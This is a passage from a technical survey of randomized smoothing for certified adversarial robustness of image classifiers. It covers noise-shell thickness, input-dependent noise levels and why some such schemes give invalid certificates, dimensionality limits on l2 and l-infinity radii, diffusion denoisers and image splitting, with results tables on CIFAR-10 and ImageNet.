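| 4 | 38.0% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 21.5% |
| 8 | 38.0% | 21.6% | 11.5% | 21.6% |

The largest difference at any tested radius was 0.7 percentage points. The standard deviation of the length falls by almost two-thirds between the first row and the last, with no visible effect on the certificates.

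They then made the same change to the noise of Li and colleagues, with d − 2k = 8 for ImageNet. This noise already has a thick shell, and a lower exponent makes it thicker. Lower exponents made the results much worse with real networks, although exponents below 2 would usually improve the theorem's constant if the base classifier met the concentration assumption perfectly.

In the next table, the second column gives the standard deviation of the noise length as a share of its root-mean-square length. The third gives a prediction from the radial rule for a nearly tied single vote. The last two give the certified accuracy that Shu and colleagues measured on ImageNet with double sampling.

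| Noise | Spread of the length | Predicted certified radius, compared with Gaussian | Accuracy at radius 1.0 | Accuracy at radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick shell, exponent 0.25 | 60% | 48% | 20.1% | 0.0% |
| Thick shell, exponent 0.5 | 45% | 69% | 26.3% | 3.1% |
| Thick shell, exponent 1 | 33% | 83% | 32.8% | 13.1% |
| Thick shell, exponent 2 | 25% | 90% | 35.2% | 18.8% |
| Thick shell, exponent 4 | 19% | 94% | 36.4% | 20.2% |
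| Thick shell, exponent 8 | 15% | 96% | 36.8% | 20.7% |
| Gaussian | 0.2% | 100% | 38.0% | 21.5% |

Certified accuracy rises steadily as the shell gets thinner, and Gaussian noise does best. The prediction in the third column suggests why. In a thick shell, noise of length R responds to a small shift like Gaussian noise at level R/√d, so an attacker can change more votes with a given perturbation when the noise is shorter. For a nearly tied vote, the certified radius is therefore inversely proportional to the average of 1/R. If we fix the mean squared length, that average is smallest when every noise vector has the same length, because very short vectors weaken the certificate more than very long ones strengthen it.

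By this measure, the near-constant length of Gaussian noise is an advantage. Zhang and colleagues were right that inputs with shorter noise are easier to classify, but shorter noise also certifies less, and mixing short and long noise certifies less than keeping the length nearly constant. Noise exactly on the sphere would certify nothing, but Gaussian noise is far from that extreme.

Thicker shells benefit more from the second vote. Shu and colleagues found that its gain over a single vote shrank as they raised the exponent of the thick-shelled noise, which thins the shell. But the gain never made up for the noise's weaker results with a single vote, and they think this family of noise is unlikely to overtake the Gaussian.

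The choice of networks doesn't easily explain the Gaussian's lead. Shu and colleagues had trained all of them on the thick-shelled noise with exponent 2, which should have favoured that noise. That training may explain part of the collapse at the lowest exponents, where the noise was least like the training noise. Li and colleagues hope that training designed for double sampling will produce networks that come closer to meeting the concentration assumption, since existing methods were developed for the single-vote certificate. One of their results suggests that training matters. When they applied thick-shelled noise to an ImageNet network trained on Gaussian noise, double sampling roughly doubled the certified radius. Training on thick-shelled noise raised certified accuracy, but it helped the single vote more, so double sampling added less.

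## Can the noise level differ from one input to the next?

The noise level can vary between inputs, but a certificate can't extend from one input to another unless their noise levels are almost identical. For an ImageNet picture with a p_A of 0.99, a difference in noise level of just over 0.4% leaves no certificate. The best solution so far is to keep the level constant throughout the region that the certificate covers.

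No single σ suits every picture. Suppose a picture is a distance of 3 from a flat boundary. With 100,000 noisy copies, its certified radius can't exceed 1.91 at σ = 0.5, but at σ = 1 it is about 2.9. A picture close to a boundary, or in a class that occupies a compact region, may need a lower σ to keep its correct label. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposed choosing the σ that gives each picture its largest certified radius. But the attacked picture then also gets its own σ, and the usual proof doesn't cover this case because it compares two sets of noisy copies with the same σ.

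### Different noise levels give different shells

Noise at levels σ₀ and σ₁ lies near spheres whose radii differ by |σ₀ − σ₁|√d, while the length of the noise varies by only about 0.7σ. For ImageNet, noise has a length of about 194.0 at σ = 0.5 and about 190.1 at σ = 0.49. If we guess the noise level by checking whether the length is above or below 192, we will be wrong less than once in 40 million draws.

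A base classifier's output can depend heavily on this difference. Suppose it gives the correct label only to points whose distance from the original picture is between 193.1 and 194.9. At σ = 0.5, 99% of the noisy copies get that label, but at σ = 0.49 fewer than one in 10^17 do, even if the picture is unchanged.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how easy it is to tell two distributions apart. It is the average logarithm of their density ratio, taken over draws from one of them. If an attacker moves the picture by δ and the noise level changes by a small amount Δσ, the divergence is approximately

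d(Δσ/σ)² + ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)

Only the first term grows with the dimension, because each coordinate of the noise is another measurement of σ. A 1% change in the noise level contributes 0.08 for MNIST, 0.31 for CIFAR-10 and 15 for ImageNet. Moving the image by 1.16 at σ = 0.5 contributes 2.7 in any dimension.

We can turn this into an approximate certificate. The attack shifts the component of the noise along δ by ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations. The change in level shifts the length by √(2d)|Δσ|/σ standard deviations. These two quantities are nearly independent and normal, so the two shifts combine by Pythagoras, and the half-space argument for a fixed σ then applies to the combined shift. The winning label is safe if

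‖δ‖²/σ² + 2d(Δσ/σ)² < Φ⁻¹(p_A)²

The left-hand side is twice the divergence. The table shows the largest distance this allows at σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99.

| Difference in noise level | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.1% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.13 |
| 0.4% | 1.16 | 1.15 | 0.39 |
| 1% | 1.15 | 1.10 | None |
| 2% | 1.09 | 0.86 | None |
| 5% | 0.61 | None | None |

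### The exact worst case

Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) worked out the exact version in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*. As in the fixed-σ proof, they rank points by their density ratio to find the worst base classifier. But with different noise levels, the components perpendicular to δ no longer cancel in that ratio, so the worst classifier's boundary is a sphere instead of a hyperplane.

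If the attacked picture has the lower noise level, the worst-case errors fill a ball. Its centre lies on the line from the original picture through the attacked one, at a distance from the original of

‖δ‖ σ₀² / (σ₀² − σ₁²)

If the noise level is higher at the attacked picture, the errors fill the region outside a ball whose centre lies on the opposite side of the original picture. For CIFAR-10 with σ₀ = 0.5 and a perturbation of length 1, if the level is instead 1% lower at the attacked picture, the ball's centre is about 50 from the original picture and its radius is about 56. As the two levels approach each other, the centre moves to infinity and the ball's surface flattens into the plane that bounds the usual half-space.

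The non-central chi-squared distribution, which describes the squared length of a Gaussian vector whose mean isn't zero, gives the probability that noise lands in such a ball. This probability has no simple closed formula, but a computer can evaluate it. The certificate holds when the ball contains fewer than half of the attacked picture's noisy copies.

Súkeník and colleagues prove that no certificate is possible, however close the two pictures are, if σ₁ is below σ₀ and

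σ₁/σ₀ < √(1 − 2√(−ln(1 − p_A)/d))

This condition guarantees failure, but certification may also fail at smaller differences. Súkeník and colleagues derive it from a slightly sharper bound, which they describe as very tight. We can check this using the shell. If the input hasn't moved, the worst-case ball is centred on it and contains the shortest 1% of the noise at σ₀. Certification fails when half of the noise at σ₁ also falls inside this ball. For that to happen, the shell's radius must shrink by 2.33 standard deviations of the noise's length, so σ must fall by a fraction 1.64/√d.

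| Data set | Drop in σ that rules out a certificate, by the formula | Drop at which certification fails, from the shell |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.0% | 5.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.55% | 0.42% |

The formula's thresholds are about a third too high because its proof uses a Chernoff bound, which overestimates the probability of unusually short noise. Raising σ causes failure at about the same size of change as lowering it.

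*SmoothMix* (2021) proves a similar result for any noise with independent, identically distributed coordinates and a finite fourth moment. If two inputs have different noise levels, the worst-case share of the winning label at the second input is at most a constant divided by d, however close the inputs are. The proof uses a base classifier that recognises only one shell, like the one above. For Gaussian noise, the share falls much faster than 1/d.

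### Schemes without a valid guarantee

The first version of the method by Alfarra and colleagues chose σ separately for each input and then applied the fixed-σ formula. Súkeník and colleagues give a two-dimensional counterexample. The base classifier assigns one class to a disc of radius 1 around the origin and another to everything else. For an input at distance 50 from the origin, raising σ keeps increasing the formula's radius, because the disc is so small that noise rarely lands in it. With enough optimisation steps, the radius exceeds 50 and the certified region includes the origin. But if the search at the origin starts from σ = 0.25, it settles on a small σ and the origin gets the disc's label, so the certificate is false.

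This example also works in low dimensions. In CIFAR-10's dimension, a search that lets σ vary by a few percent between neighbouring inputs is enough to invalidate the formula. Súkeník and colleagues make the same criticism of two methods from 2021. The method by Eiras and colleagues lets the noise differ between directions as well as between inputs, and the one by Chen and colleagues tries a series of noise levels for each picture. With one possible step size in Chen and colleagues' method, neighbouring levels differ by at least 3%.

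*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) gives the general rule that the original and attacked pictures must have the same noise distribution. The fixed-σ formula requires this, but the exact calculation allows small differences.

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledged the problem in a later version and added a memory that stores every picture the system has classified, with its label and certified ball. If a new picture falls inside a stored ball, it gets the stored label. If its own ball overlaps one with a different label, the system shrinks the new ball until they no longer overlap. They report that, with this addition, choosing σ for each picture raised the certified accuracy of the best existing network at a radius of 0.5 by 5.4% on CIFAR-10 and 2.8% on ImageNet, without retraining.

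The memory prevents contradictions within one session, but it makes the answers depend on the order in which pictures arrive. An attacker could exploit this by submitting a chosen picture first. Two phones running the same classifier could also give contradictory certificates unless they shared a memory. Súkeník and colleagues raise the same problem of order for an earlier method by Wang and colleagues, which divides the space into regions of constant σ as pictures arrive.

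A more basic objection is that the fixed-σ formula has no particular justification once the memory alone provides the guarantee. Alfarra and colleagues never found overlapping balls with different labels in their experiments, so the memory never had to change a radius. This is weak evidence that the radii are meaningful, because test pictures are far apart. Súkeník and colleagues point out that we could give all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures a radius of 4 or 5, whatever their votes, and probably find no contradictions.

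### Letting the level change slowly

Súkeník and colleagues instead limit how fast σ can change. Its logarithm may change by at most r per unit of distance, so σ stays between σ₀e^(−rR) and σ₀e^(rR) within a distance R of the picture. They prove that if certification works at both extremes, it works at every level in between. The certified radius is therefore the largest R up to which both extremes pass the exact test.

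Their noise level depends on the average distance from the picture to its 20 nearest training pictures:

σ(x) = σ_b exp(r(average distance − m))

Here σ_b is a base noise level and m is a constant. The idea is that isolated pictures tend to be further from a decision boundary and can tolerate more noise. On CIFAR-10, with r = 0.01 and m = 5, the average σ is only about 5% above σ_b, which is close to the lowest σ in the test set.

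Even this small variation has a cost. Substituting Δσ/σ = rR into the approximate condition gives

certified radius ≈ σΦ⁻¹(p_A) / √(1 + 2d r²σ²)

For CIFAR-10 with r = 0.01, this is a loss of 0.4% at σ = 0.12 and 7% at σ = 0.5, compared with a constant noise level. For ImageNet at σ = 0.5, the loss would be 66%. Súkeník and colleagues did not test ImageNet because the chi-squared calculation becomes numerically unstable in such high dimensions.

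The results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST follow this pattern. The varying level certified more inputs than a constant level at σ_b = 0.12 and 0.25, mainly at large radii, but generally fewer at 0.50. The varying level was higher on average, so a fairer comparison set the constant level equal to that average. The varying level then had no advantage in certified accuracy, even at 0.12. On CIFAR-10, the two methods' accuracy without any attack differed by at most 0.1 percentage points. The gap between classes narrowed slightly at the two higher levels, but by too little to draw a conclusion. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) likewise finds no notable improvement over a constant level.

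The method did better on synthetic data designed so that distance to neighbours matched distance to the boundary. In 60 dimensions, one setting raised accuracy from 83% to 85% and increased the certified radii. But r had to fall from 0.2 in two dimensions to 0.005 in 400, where accuracy no longer improved. For real images, Súkeník and colleagues suspect ordinary distance poorly reflects how similar their contents are, and hope a better measure will help. Even a perfect measure would not remove the limit on how fast σ can change.

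### Keeping the level constant nearby

If σ is exactly the same throughout a ball around the picture, the fixed-σ proof works inside that ball, whatever happens outside it. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, use a second smoothed classifier to guarantee this. Its labels are noise levels instead of objects:

1. Add noise at a fixed level, such as σ = 1, and let the second classifier vote on which of a few levels suits the picture best. For CIFAR-10 the choices are 0.25, 0.5 and 1.
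2. Calculate a certified radius for that vote. Within this radius, the choice of level can't change.
3. Add noise at the chosen level, classify the picture as usual and calculate a second certified radius.
4. Report the smaller of the two radii.

Each certificate gets half of the permitted 0.1% chance of error, which barely reduces the radius. At σ = 1, with an observed vote share of 0.99 from 100,000 copies, the radius falls from 2.290 to 2.288. The method needs no memory, and its answers don't depend on the order of the pictures.

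Sun and colleagues have more freedom to vary σ between inputs because they keep it constant within each certified ball. They attribute this freedom to using the proof based on Φ⁻¹ of the vote share instead of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, but the two proofs give the same certificate when σ is constant. At the boundary where σ switches from 0.5 to 1, the radius of the ImageNet noise shell jumps from 194 to 388. No certified ball can cross this boundary, so an image close to it gets a small certified radius even if both noise levels would give it the same label.

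Sun and colleagues tested this with base classifiers that first remove noise with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures. The next table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet with 10,000 copies per vote. Multiscale is an earlier method that tries several fixed noise levels and uses the largest one that certifies the picture.

| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
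|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Fixed σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Dual, same classifier | 67.8% | 54.6% | 40.4% | 28.0% | 15.6% |
| Dual, fine-tuned classifier | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |

The fine-tuned dual method beats Multiscale at the three middle radii but falls well behind it at 2.0. At every radius in the table, one of the fixed levels, even without fine-tuning, does better than the dual method. But the dual method covers a wider range of radii than either fixed level alone. At a radius of 1.0 it certifies 48.0% of pictures, compared with 37.4% for σ = 1, and at 2.0 it certifies 17.0%, where σ = 0.5 certifies none. This is useful if nobody knows in advance how large the attacks will be.

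The clearest gain came on CIFAR-10 when σ could be only 0.25 or 0.5. Compared with a fixed σ of 0.5 and the same classifier, accuracy without an attack rose from 73.5% to 78.4%, while certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 fell only from 49.5% to 48.4%. Certified accuracy at that radius was lower with more levels, at 41.3% for three and 35.0% for four (from 0.25 to 1), probably because each extra level makes the choice harder and adds boundaries where the choice can switch.

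The second vote raises the average certification time on CIFAR-10 from 14.1 to 22.6 seconds per picture. Training takes much more compute for large pictures, because finding the best noise level for each training picture means certifying that picture at every candidate level. Even with only 100 noisy copies per level, this search took about 5,400 GPU-hours for ImageNet, compared with 6 for CIFAR-10.

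## Does certification get harder as images get larger?

At the same noise level σ and the same p_A, images of every size get the same certified ℓ2 radius. The certified ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d unless σ increases to compensate. Larger images can be classified under more noise because neighbouring pixels contain largely the same information, but in practice σ could not be raised enough to keep the ℓ∞ radius from shrinking.

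### Can a larger image take more noise?

Saremi and Srivastava object that randomized smoothing certifies a radius much smaller than the length of the noise it adds. In their example of an input with a million coordinates, the noise has a length of 1,000σ, but any realistic number of noisy copies limits the certified radius to about 4σ, or 0.4% of that length. The percentage keeps falling as the number of coordinates grows.

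The proof uses only the noise component along the perturbation, so the length of the noise vector doesn't affect it. But the base classifier has to find the label despite noise in every coordinate, which can make it less accurate. Saremi and Srivastava argue that each extra coordinate gives the noise another direction in which to push an image away from the region where real images lie. They admit the argument is far from rigorous.

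Cohen and colleagues had already replied to this kind of worry. At σ = 0.5, a hummingbird is easy to recognise in a 224-by-224 image but hard to recognise in a 56-by-56 version of it. They turn this observation into a proof:

1. Take a smoothed classifier for small images that uses noise level σ.
2. Build a base classifier for images twice as wide and twice as high. It averages each 2-by-2 square of pixels and passes the resulting small image to the old base classifier.
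3. Add noise at level 2σ to the large image. Averaging four independent draws halves their standard deviation, so the small image has noise at level σ, as before.
4. The votes are therefore the same, but the noise level has doubled, so the certified radius doubles too.

When an image's width and height double, the certified radius must also double to keep the guarantee equally strong per pixel, because copying each value of a perturbation onto four pixels doubles its ℓ2 length. A 224-by-224 ImageNet image has 49 times as many coordinates as a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image, so averaging 7-by-7 squares would allow seven times the noise. A classifier that certifies a radius of 1.16 at σ = 0.5 on the smaller images would then certify 8.1 at σ = 3.5 on the larger ones.

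Such a classifier is also unaffected by any perturbation, however large, that leaves the average of each square unchanged. Kumari and colleagues review a method that obtains stronger provable guarantees by reducing the dimension in other ways.

The argument assumes that the label is still readable after averaging. Saremi and Srivastava object that averaging pixels reduces accuracy, and many of ImageNet's thousand classes would be hard to tell apart at 32 by 32 pixels. The proof shows that a large image can do at least as well as its own reduced version, but not that a task that needs fine detail can tolerate more noise.

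Cohen and colleagues' results suggest that larger images make certification only a little easier. The table gives accuracy without an attack and certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0.

| σ | CIFAR-10, no attack | ImageNet, no attack | CIFAR-10, radius 1.0 | ImageNet, radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 77% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 57% | 22% | 37% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 44% | 22% | 33% |

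Raising σ from 0.25 to 1 reduced the number of images classified correctly by 39% for the CIFAR-10 classifier and 34% for the ImageNet classifier. If ImageNet images tolerated seven times as much noise as CIFAR-10 images, σ = 1 would reduce ImageNet accuracy no more than σ = 0.14 reduces CIFAR-10 accuracy, which was still 83% at σ = 0.12. The comparison is rough because ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes. Li and colleagues also note that certified ℓ2 radii have not increased on larger data sets.

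### Attacks that change every pixel slightly

If an attacker may change each coordinate by at most ε, the perturbation can have an ℓ2 length of up to ε√d, which it reaches when every coordinate changes by the full ε. The certified ℓ∞ radius is therefore the certified ℓ2 radius divided by √d. Gaussian votes alone can't certify a larger ℓ∞ radius, because the boundary of the worst-case half-space might be perpendicular to one of these longest perturbations.

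With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, a unanimous vote certifies an ℓ2 radius of 1.91. The table converts this radius into brightness steps. The last column gives the lowest σ at which a unanimous vote would certify a change of 8 steps in every coordinate.

| Data set | √d | Largest certified ℓ∞ radius at σ = 0.5 | σ needed for 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 | 17 steps | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 55 | 8.8 steps | 0.46 |
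| ImageNet | 388 | 1.25 steps | 3.2 |

Researchers commonly test attacks that change each pixel value by up to 8 or 16 steps out of 255. For ImageNet, certifying even 8 steps would require noise with a standard deviation more than three times the range from black to white, and the base classifier would still have to label every noisy copy correctly.

Three papers from 2020 show that changing the noise can't remove the factor of √d for ℓ∞ attacks, although Cohen and colleagues had suspected that a different kind of noise might suit other types of attack. The 2020 results cover all ℓp lengths with p above 2. The ℓp length is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute changes, and it approaches the ℓ∞ length as p grows. A perturbation's ℓ2 length can be up to d^(1/2 − 1/p) times its ℓp length. For ImageNet this factor is 20 when p = 4, and 388 for ℓ∞.

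*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that the largest certifiable ℓp radius falls at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) for a large class of noise with independent, identically distributed coordinates. Gaussian noise at a fixed σ achieves this rate, so other noise in the class can improve only the constant.

#### How much noise does an ℓ∞ guarantee need?

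Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow any noise distribution and ask how large the noise has to be. They require a guarantee that holds for every base classifier. Whenever the winner leads the runner-up by more than a share γ of the votes, no perturbation of ℓp length up to ε may change the label. The proof has three main steps:

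1. If some allowed perturbation moved the noise distribution by a total variation distance of more than γ, a base classifier could exploit the difference and violate the guarantee. Every allowed shift must therefore have a distance of at most γ.
2. In one dimension, suppose that shifting the noise by w changes its distribution by at most γ. Then no interval of width w can contain more than a share γ of the noise, so the noise has to spread over a range of at least about w/γ.
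3. In d dimensions, the longest allowed perturbations have an ℓ2 length of ε·d^(1/2 − 1/p). At least d/2 of them are perpendicular to one another. Applying the one-dimensional result along each and adding the squares by Pythagoras gives a lower bound on the total noise.

The result is

mean squared length of the noise ≥ ε² d^(2 − 2/p) (1 − γ) / (800γ²)

For ℓ∞ attacks, the variance of the noise in each coordinate has to grow in proportion to d, and the standard deviation in proportion to √d. Blum and colleagues show that this growth affects at least 99% of the coordinates, so the noise can't be confined to a few unimportant pixels. They conclude that Gaussian smoothing followed by division by √d is almost optimal.

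The bound's growth rate is more informative than its constant. To certify ImageNet images against changes of up to 8 brightness steps per pixel when the top class leads by half the votes, the bound requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.61. Gaussian noise needs 18, about 30 times as much.

Blum and colleagues also infer that noise with independent, identically distributed coordinates must be heavy-tailed. This doesn't follow, because Gaussian noise with σ proportional to √d meets their requirement and has light tails. Their inequality sets a minimum for the tail at only one distance, which doesn't determine how the tail behaves further out.

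#### Does useful noise have to preserve every pixel?

Yang and colleagues criticise this kind of result as indirect because it shows that the noise must be large but not that classification fails. Their own theorem, already described for ℓ2 attacks, instead treats noise as useful only if any two images at least a distance of 1 apart can still be distinguished after it is added. For ℓ∞ attacks, the theorem limits the certified radius to a constant times 1/√d, unless the vote is very one-sided.

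The √d arises because weak evidence adds up across coordinates. Changing one coordinate by 1 gives an ℓ∞ length of 1, so the noise must leave that change detectable. Changing all d coordinates by 1/√d each gives only weak evidence in any one coordinate, but with Gaussian noise the combined change is exactly as detectable as the single one. Noise that leaves the single change detectable therefore can't hide the combined change, even though its ℓ∞ length is only 1/√d.

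For ℓ∞, Yang and colleagues' usefulness condition requires the noise to preserve a change to one colour value of one pixel. They call the condition very mild, but a classifier of photographs can usually work without meeting it. In the example with 7-by-7 averaging, where σ is 3.5, changing one coordinate from its minimum to its maximum alters any label's vote share by at most 11 percentage points, compared with 68 at σ = 0.5. The noise nearly hides the change, but the classifier can still work if the label is recognisable at 32 by 32 pixels.

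The impossibility results and the averaging argument are therefore compatible. A constant ℓ∞ radius requires σ to grow as √d, and averaging lets σ grow at that rate if the extra pixels add nothing the classifier needs. Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise eventually dominates the image, which assumes that at some point the pixels are no longer redundant enough to average the noise away. ImageNet images seem to reach that point well before σ reaches 3.2.

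Changing the shape of the noise helps little. The ideal shape against ℓ∞ attacks is a complicated polytope that is hard to sample from. Yang and colleagues show that a ball approximates it to within a constant factor, and on CIFAR-10 ball-shaped noise certified more than cube-shaped noise. Measuring more than vote shares could get around their theorem, but an existing method that does this thoroughly is 100 times slower. They also suggest taking advantage of tasks with many classes, since the theorem covers two classes and current certificates compare only the top two.

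### Does the ℓ2 radius shrink too?

Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, prove a limit for ℓ2 attacks that contains a factor of 1/√d. It applies to any continuous noise distribution that is symmetric about the origin:

certified radius < (5/√d) · R

Here R is the radius of a ball, centred on the image, that contains a share p_A/(1 − 0.0000005) of the noise. The proof chooses one base classifier and one perturbation that defeats it. The bound follows in four steps:

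1. Cut a cap off the ball with a flat face at a distance of 5R/√d from the centre. The base classifier gives the winning label in the rest of the ball and nowhere else.
2. One coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius R is nearly normal, with standard deviation R/√d. The cap begins five standard deviations out, so it covers about 3 in 10 million points of the sphere. Averaged over all directions in which the cap could face, it removes fewer than 5 in 10 million of the noise vectors in the ball, and at least one direction does no worse than the average.
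3. With the cap facing in that direction, the remaining region contains at least a share p_A of the noise, so the classifier is consistent with the vote.
4. Move the image towards the cap by 5R/√d. A noisy copy can now get the winning label only if its noise points away from the cap. By symmetry, at most half of the noise does.

For Gaussian noise, the ball must reach the shell, so R is about σ√d. The two factors of √d cancel, and the bound is about 5σ in every dimension. More precisely, R is σ√d + 0.71σΦ⁻¹(p_A). At p_A = 0.99, this gives a bound of 5.3σ for MNIST, 5.1σ for CIFAR-10 and 5.0σ for ImageNet. The actual certificate is 2.33σ.

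The bound shrinks as 1/√d only if the total length of the noise stays fixed. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, describe the certified ℓ2 radius itself as shrinking at this rate. The curve they use to illustrate this sets σ = 1/√d, which keeps the noise length at about 1 for any image size. The next table shows how much this choice matters when p_A is 0.999.

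| Data set | Bound, σ = 0.5 | Certificate, σ = 0.5 | Bound, σ = 1/√d | Certificate, σ = 1/√d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.7 | 1.55 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.6 | 1.55 | 0.094 | 0.056 |
| ImageNet | 2.5 | 1.55 | 0.013 | 0.008 |

Cohen and colleagues' results show that base classifiers do not fail at the same noise length for all image sizes, which removes one reason for fixing the length. At σ = 0.5, the noise is seven times as long for ImageNet as for CIFAR-10, yet accuracy was 57% on ImageNet and 66% on CIFAR-10.

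For ℓp attacks with p above 2, Wu and colleagues prove a similar bound for rotationally symmetric noise, with d^(1 − 1/p) in place of √d. For Gaussian noise, the bound is about 5σ/d^(1/2 − 1/p), so at a fixed σ the radius shrinks as d grows, at the same rate Kumar and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues also discuss why training on noisy images can ease these limits in practice.

### Removing the noise first

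The certificate holds for any base classifier, including one that first tries to remove the noise. A good denoiser can therefore raise p_A, or let the classifier work at a higher σ, without changing the proof.

Saremi and Srivastava use a classical estimator for this. If y is a noisy image and f is the probability density of noisy images, the best guess at the clean image, in the sense of least squared error, is

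y + σ²∇log f(y)

The gradient points towards places where noisy images are more common. A neural network learns it from images without labels.

In a simple model, the clean images follow a Gaussian distribution centred on the origin, with standard deviation σ₀ in each coordinate. The estimator then multiplies the noisy image by β = 1/(1 + σ²/σ₀²). This shrinks the sphere of noisy copies from radius σ√d to βσ√d, but also moves its centre from x to βx. For a base classifier with a flat boundary, Saremi and Srivastava prove that the new certified radius is the distance from βx to the boundary, divided by β.

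They present this as an improvement in robustness, but in this model shrinking alone gains nothing, because the distances to the boundary shrink as well. The formula is equivalent to keeping the original image and moving the boundary 1/β times as far from the origin, so a boundary through the origin doesn't move. If β is 0.5, a boundary at a distance of 3 moves to 6. Images on the origin's side gain 3 in radius. Images on the other side lose up to 3, and those between the old and new boundaries change label.

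Real images are not Gaussian, and on MNIST the gain was large. Saremi and Srivastava first tested a linear classifier with 92% accuracy on clean digits, with and without the denoiser. They then placed a network after the denoiser and trained it on adversarial examples. The last column gives the accuracy of a strong uncertified defence against known attacks. A better attack could lower that accuracy.

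| ℓ2 radius | Linear classifier | Denoiser and linear classifier | Denoiser and trained network | Uncertified defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 56% | 81% | 80% |
| 2.0 | 1% | 28% | 57% | 67% |

At σ = 0.6, only 26 of the 10,000 test digits had a larger certified radius without the denoiser. Part of the gain probably comes from the extra network, since a denoiser followed by a linear classifier is no longer linear. The trained network also had a million noisy copies per digit, ten times as many as the linear classifiers.

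Saremi and Srivastava expect denoising to help more in higher dimensions. Suppose the realistic variations of an ImageNet image fill only 100 dimensions. At σ = 0.5, the noise has length 194, but its component within those dimensions has length only 5. An ideal denoiser would remove the rest of the noise. Saremi and Srivastava have no proof that real denoisers come close to this.

Later work replaced the small denoisers with diffusion models. Xia and colleagues compared this approach with ordinary training on noisy images, choosing the better of σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 at each radius.

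| Data set | Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Training on noise | 42.4% | 22.2% | 9.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion denoiser | 57.8% | 31.8% | 18.9% |
| ImageNet | Training on noise | 48.4% | 38.0% | 28.4% |
| ImageNet | Diffusion denoiser | 46.2% | 31.2% | 24.4% |

The denoiser helped on the small images and hurt on the large ones, the opposite of what Saremi and Srivastava expected. This can't be a general rule, because Sun and colleagues, using a diffusion denoiser at σ = 0.5, certified more ImageNet images at all three radii than either method in the table. The result seems to depend heavily on the denoiser and the classifier. The approach also takes a lot of computation. Xia and colleagues' ImageNet denoiser has 552 million parameters and must process every noisy copy.

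### Splitting the image in two

Xia and colleagues also propose to smooth two smaller images instead of one large one. They divide the image into 2-by-2 squares of pixels. One sub-image takes the two pixels on one diagonal of each square, and the other takes the remaining two. Each sub-image gets its own noise and its own base classifier, and the label with the highest average vote share wins. (They call the method dual randomized smoothing, a name that Sun and colleagues later used for a different idea.)

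Let p₁ and p₂ be the winning label's shares in the two sub-images. The certified radius is

(σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂))

If both shares equal p, this is √2·σΦ⁻¹(p), or 41% more than the usual radius. To bring the average share down to one half, an attacker has to move the two sub-images by distances a and b that add up to at least 2σΦ⁻¹(p). The sub-images have no pixels in common, so the whole perturbation has length √(a² + b²). That length is smallest when a and b are equal, which gives the formula.

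Splitting an image into two equal halves multiplies the bound of Wu and colleagues by a constant. At a fixed σ, the bound rises from about 5σ to about 7σ in every dimension. Xia and colleagues say that splitting makes the bound shrink more slowly as images grow, but a constant factor does not change how the bound scales with image size.

The gain has the same source as Cohen and colleagues' averaging. If the two sub-images were identical, averaging them pixel by pixel would reduce the noise by a factor of √2, so an ordinary smoothed classifier could use √2 times as much noise and certify the same larger radius as splitting does. Splitting helps to the extent that each half contains what the classifier needs.

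The next table gives certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images, using the better of the two noise levels at each radius. Consistency training penalises different outputs for noisy copies of the same image.

| Training | Smoothing | σ | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Whole image | 0.25, 0.50 | 48.4% | 38.0% | 28.4% | 0% |
| Noise | Split | 0.18, 0.36 | 52.0% | 38.4% | 25.4% | 0% |
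| Noise | Split | 0.25, 0.50 | 49.6% | 35.6% | 29.8% | 21.0% |
| Consistency | Whole image | 0.25, 0.50 | 54.0% | 42.2% | 35.0% | 0% |
| Consistency | Split | 0.18, 0.36 | 58.4% | 44.1% | 35.2% | 0% |
| Consistency | Split | 0.25, 0.50 | 44.6% | 39.6% | 36.6% | 29.0% |

Splitting adds about four percentage points of certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 and little at 1.0 or 1.5. The jump at 2.0 is misleading, because the whole-image method can't certify beyond 1.91 at these noise levels. Cohen and colleagues reached 19% certified accuracy at that radius by using σ = 1. Splitting doubles the number of images to classify, since each half needs its own 100,000 noisy copies.

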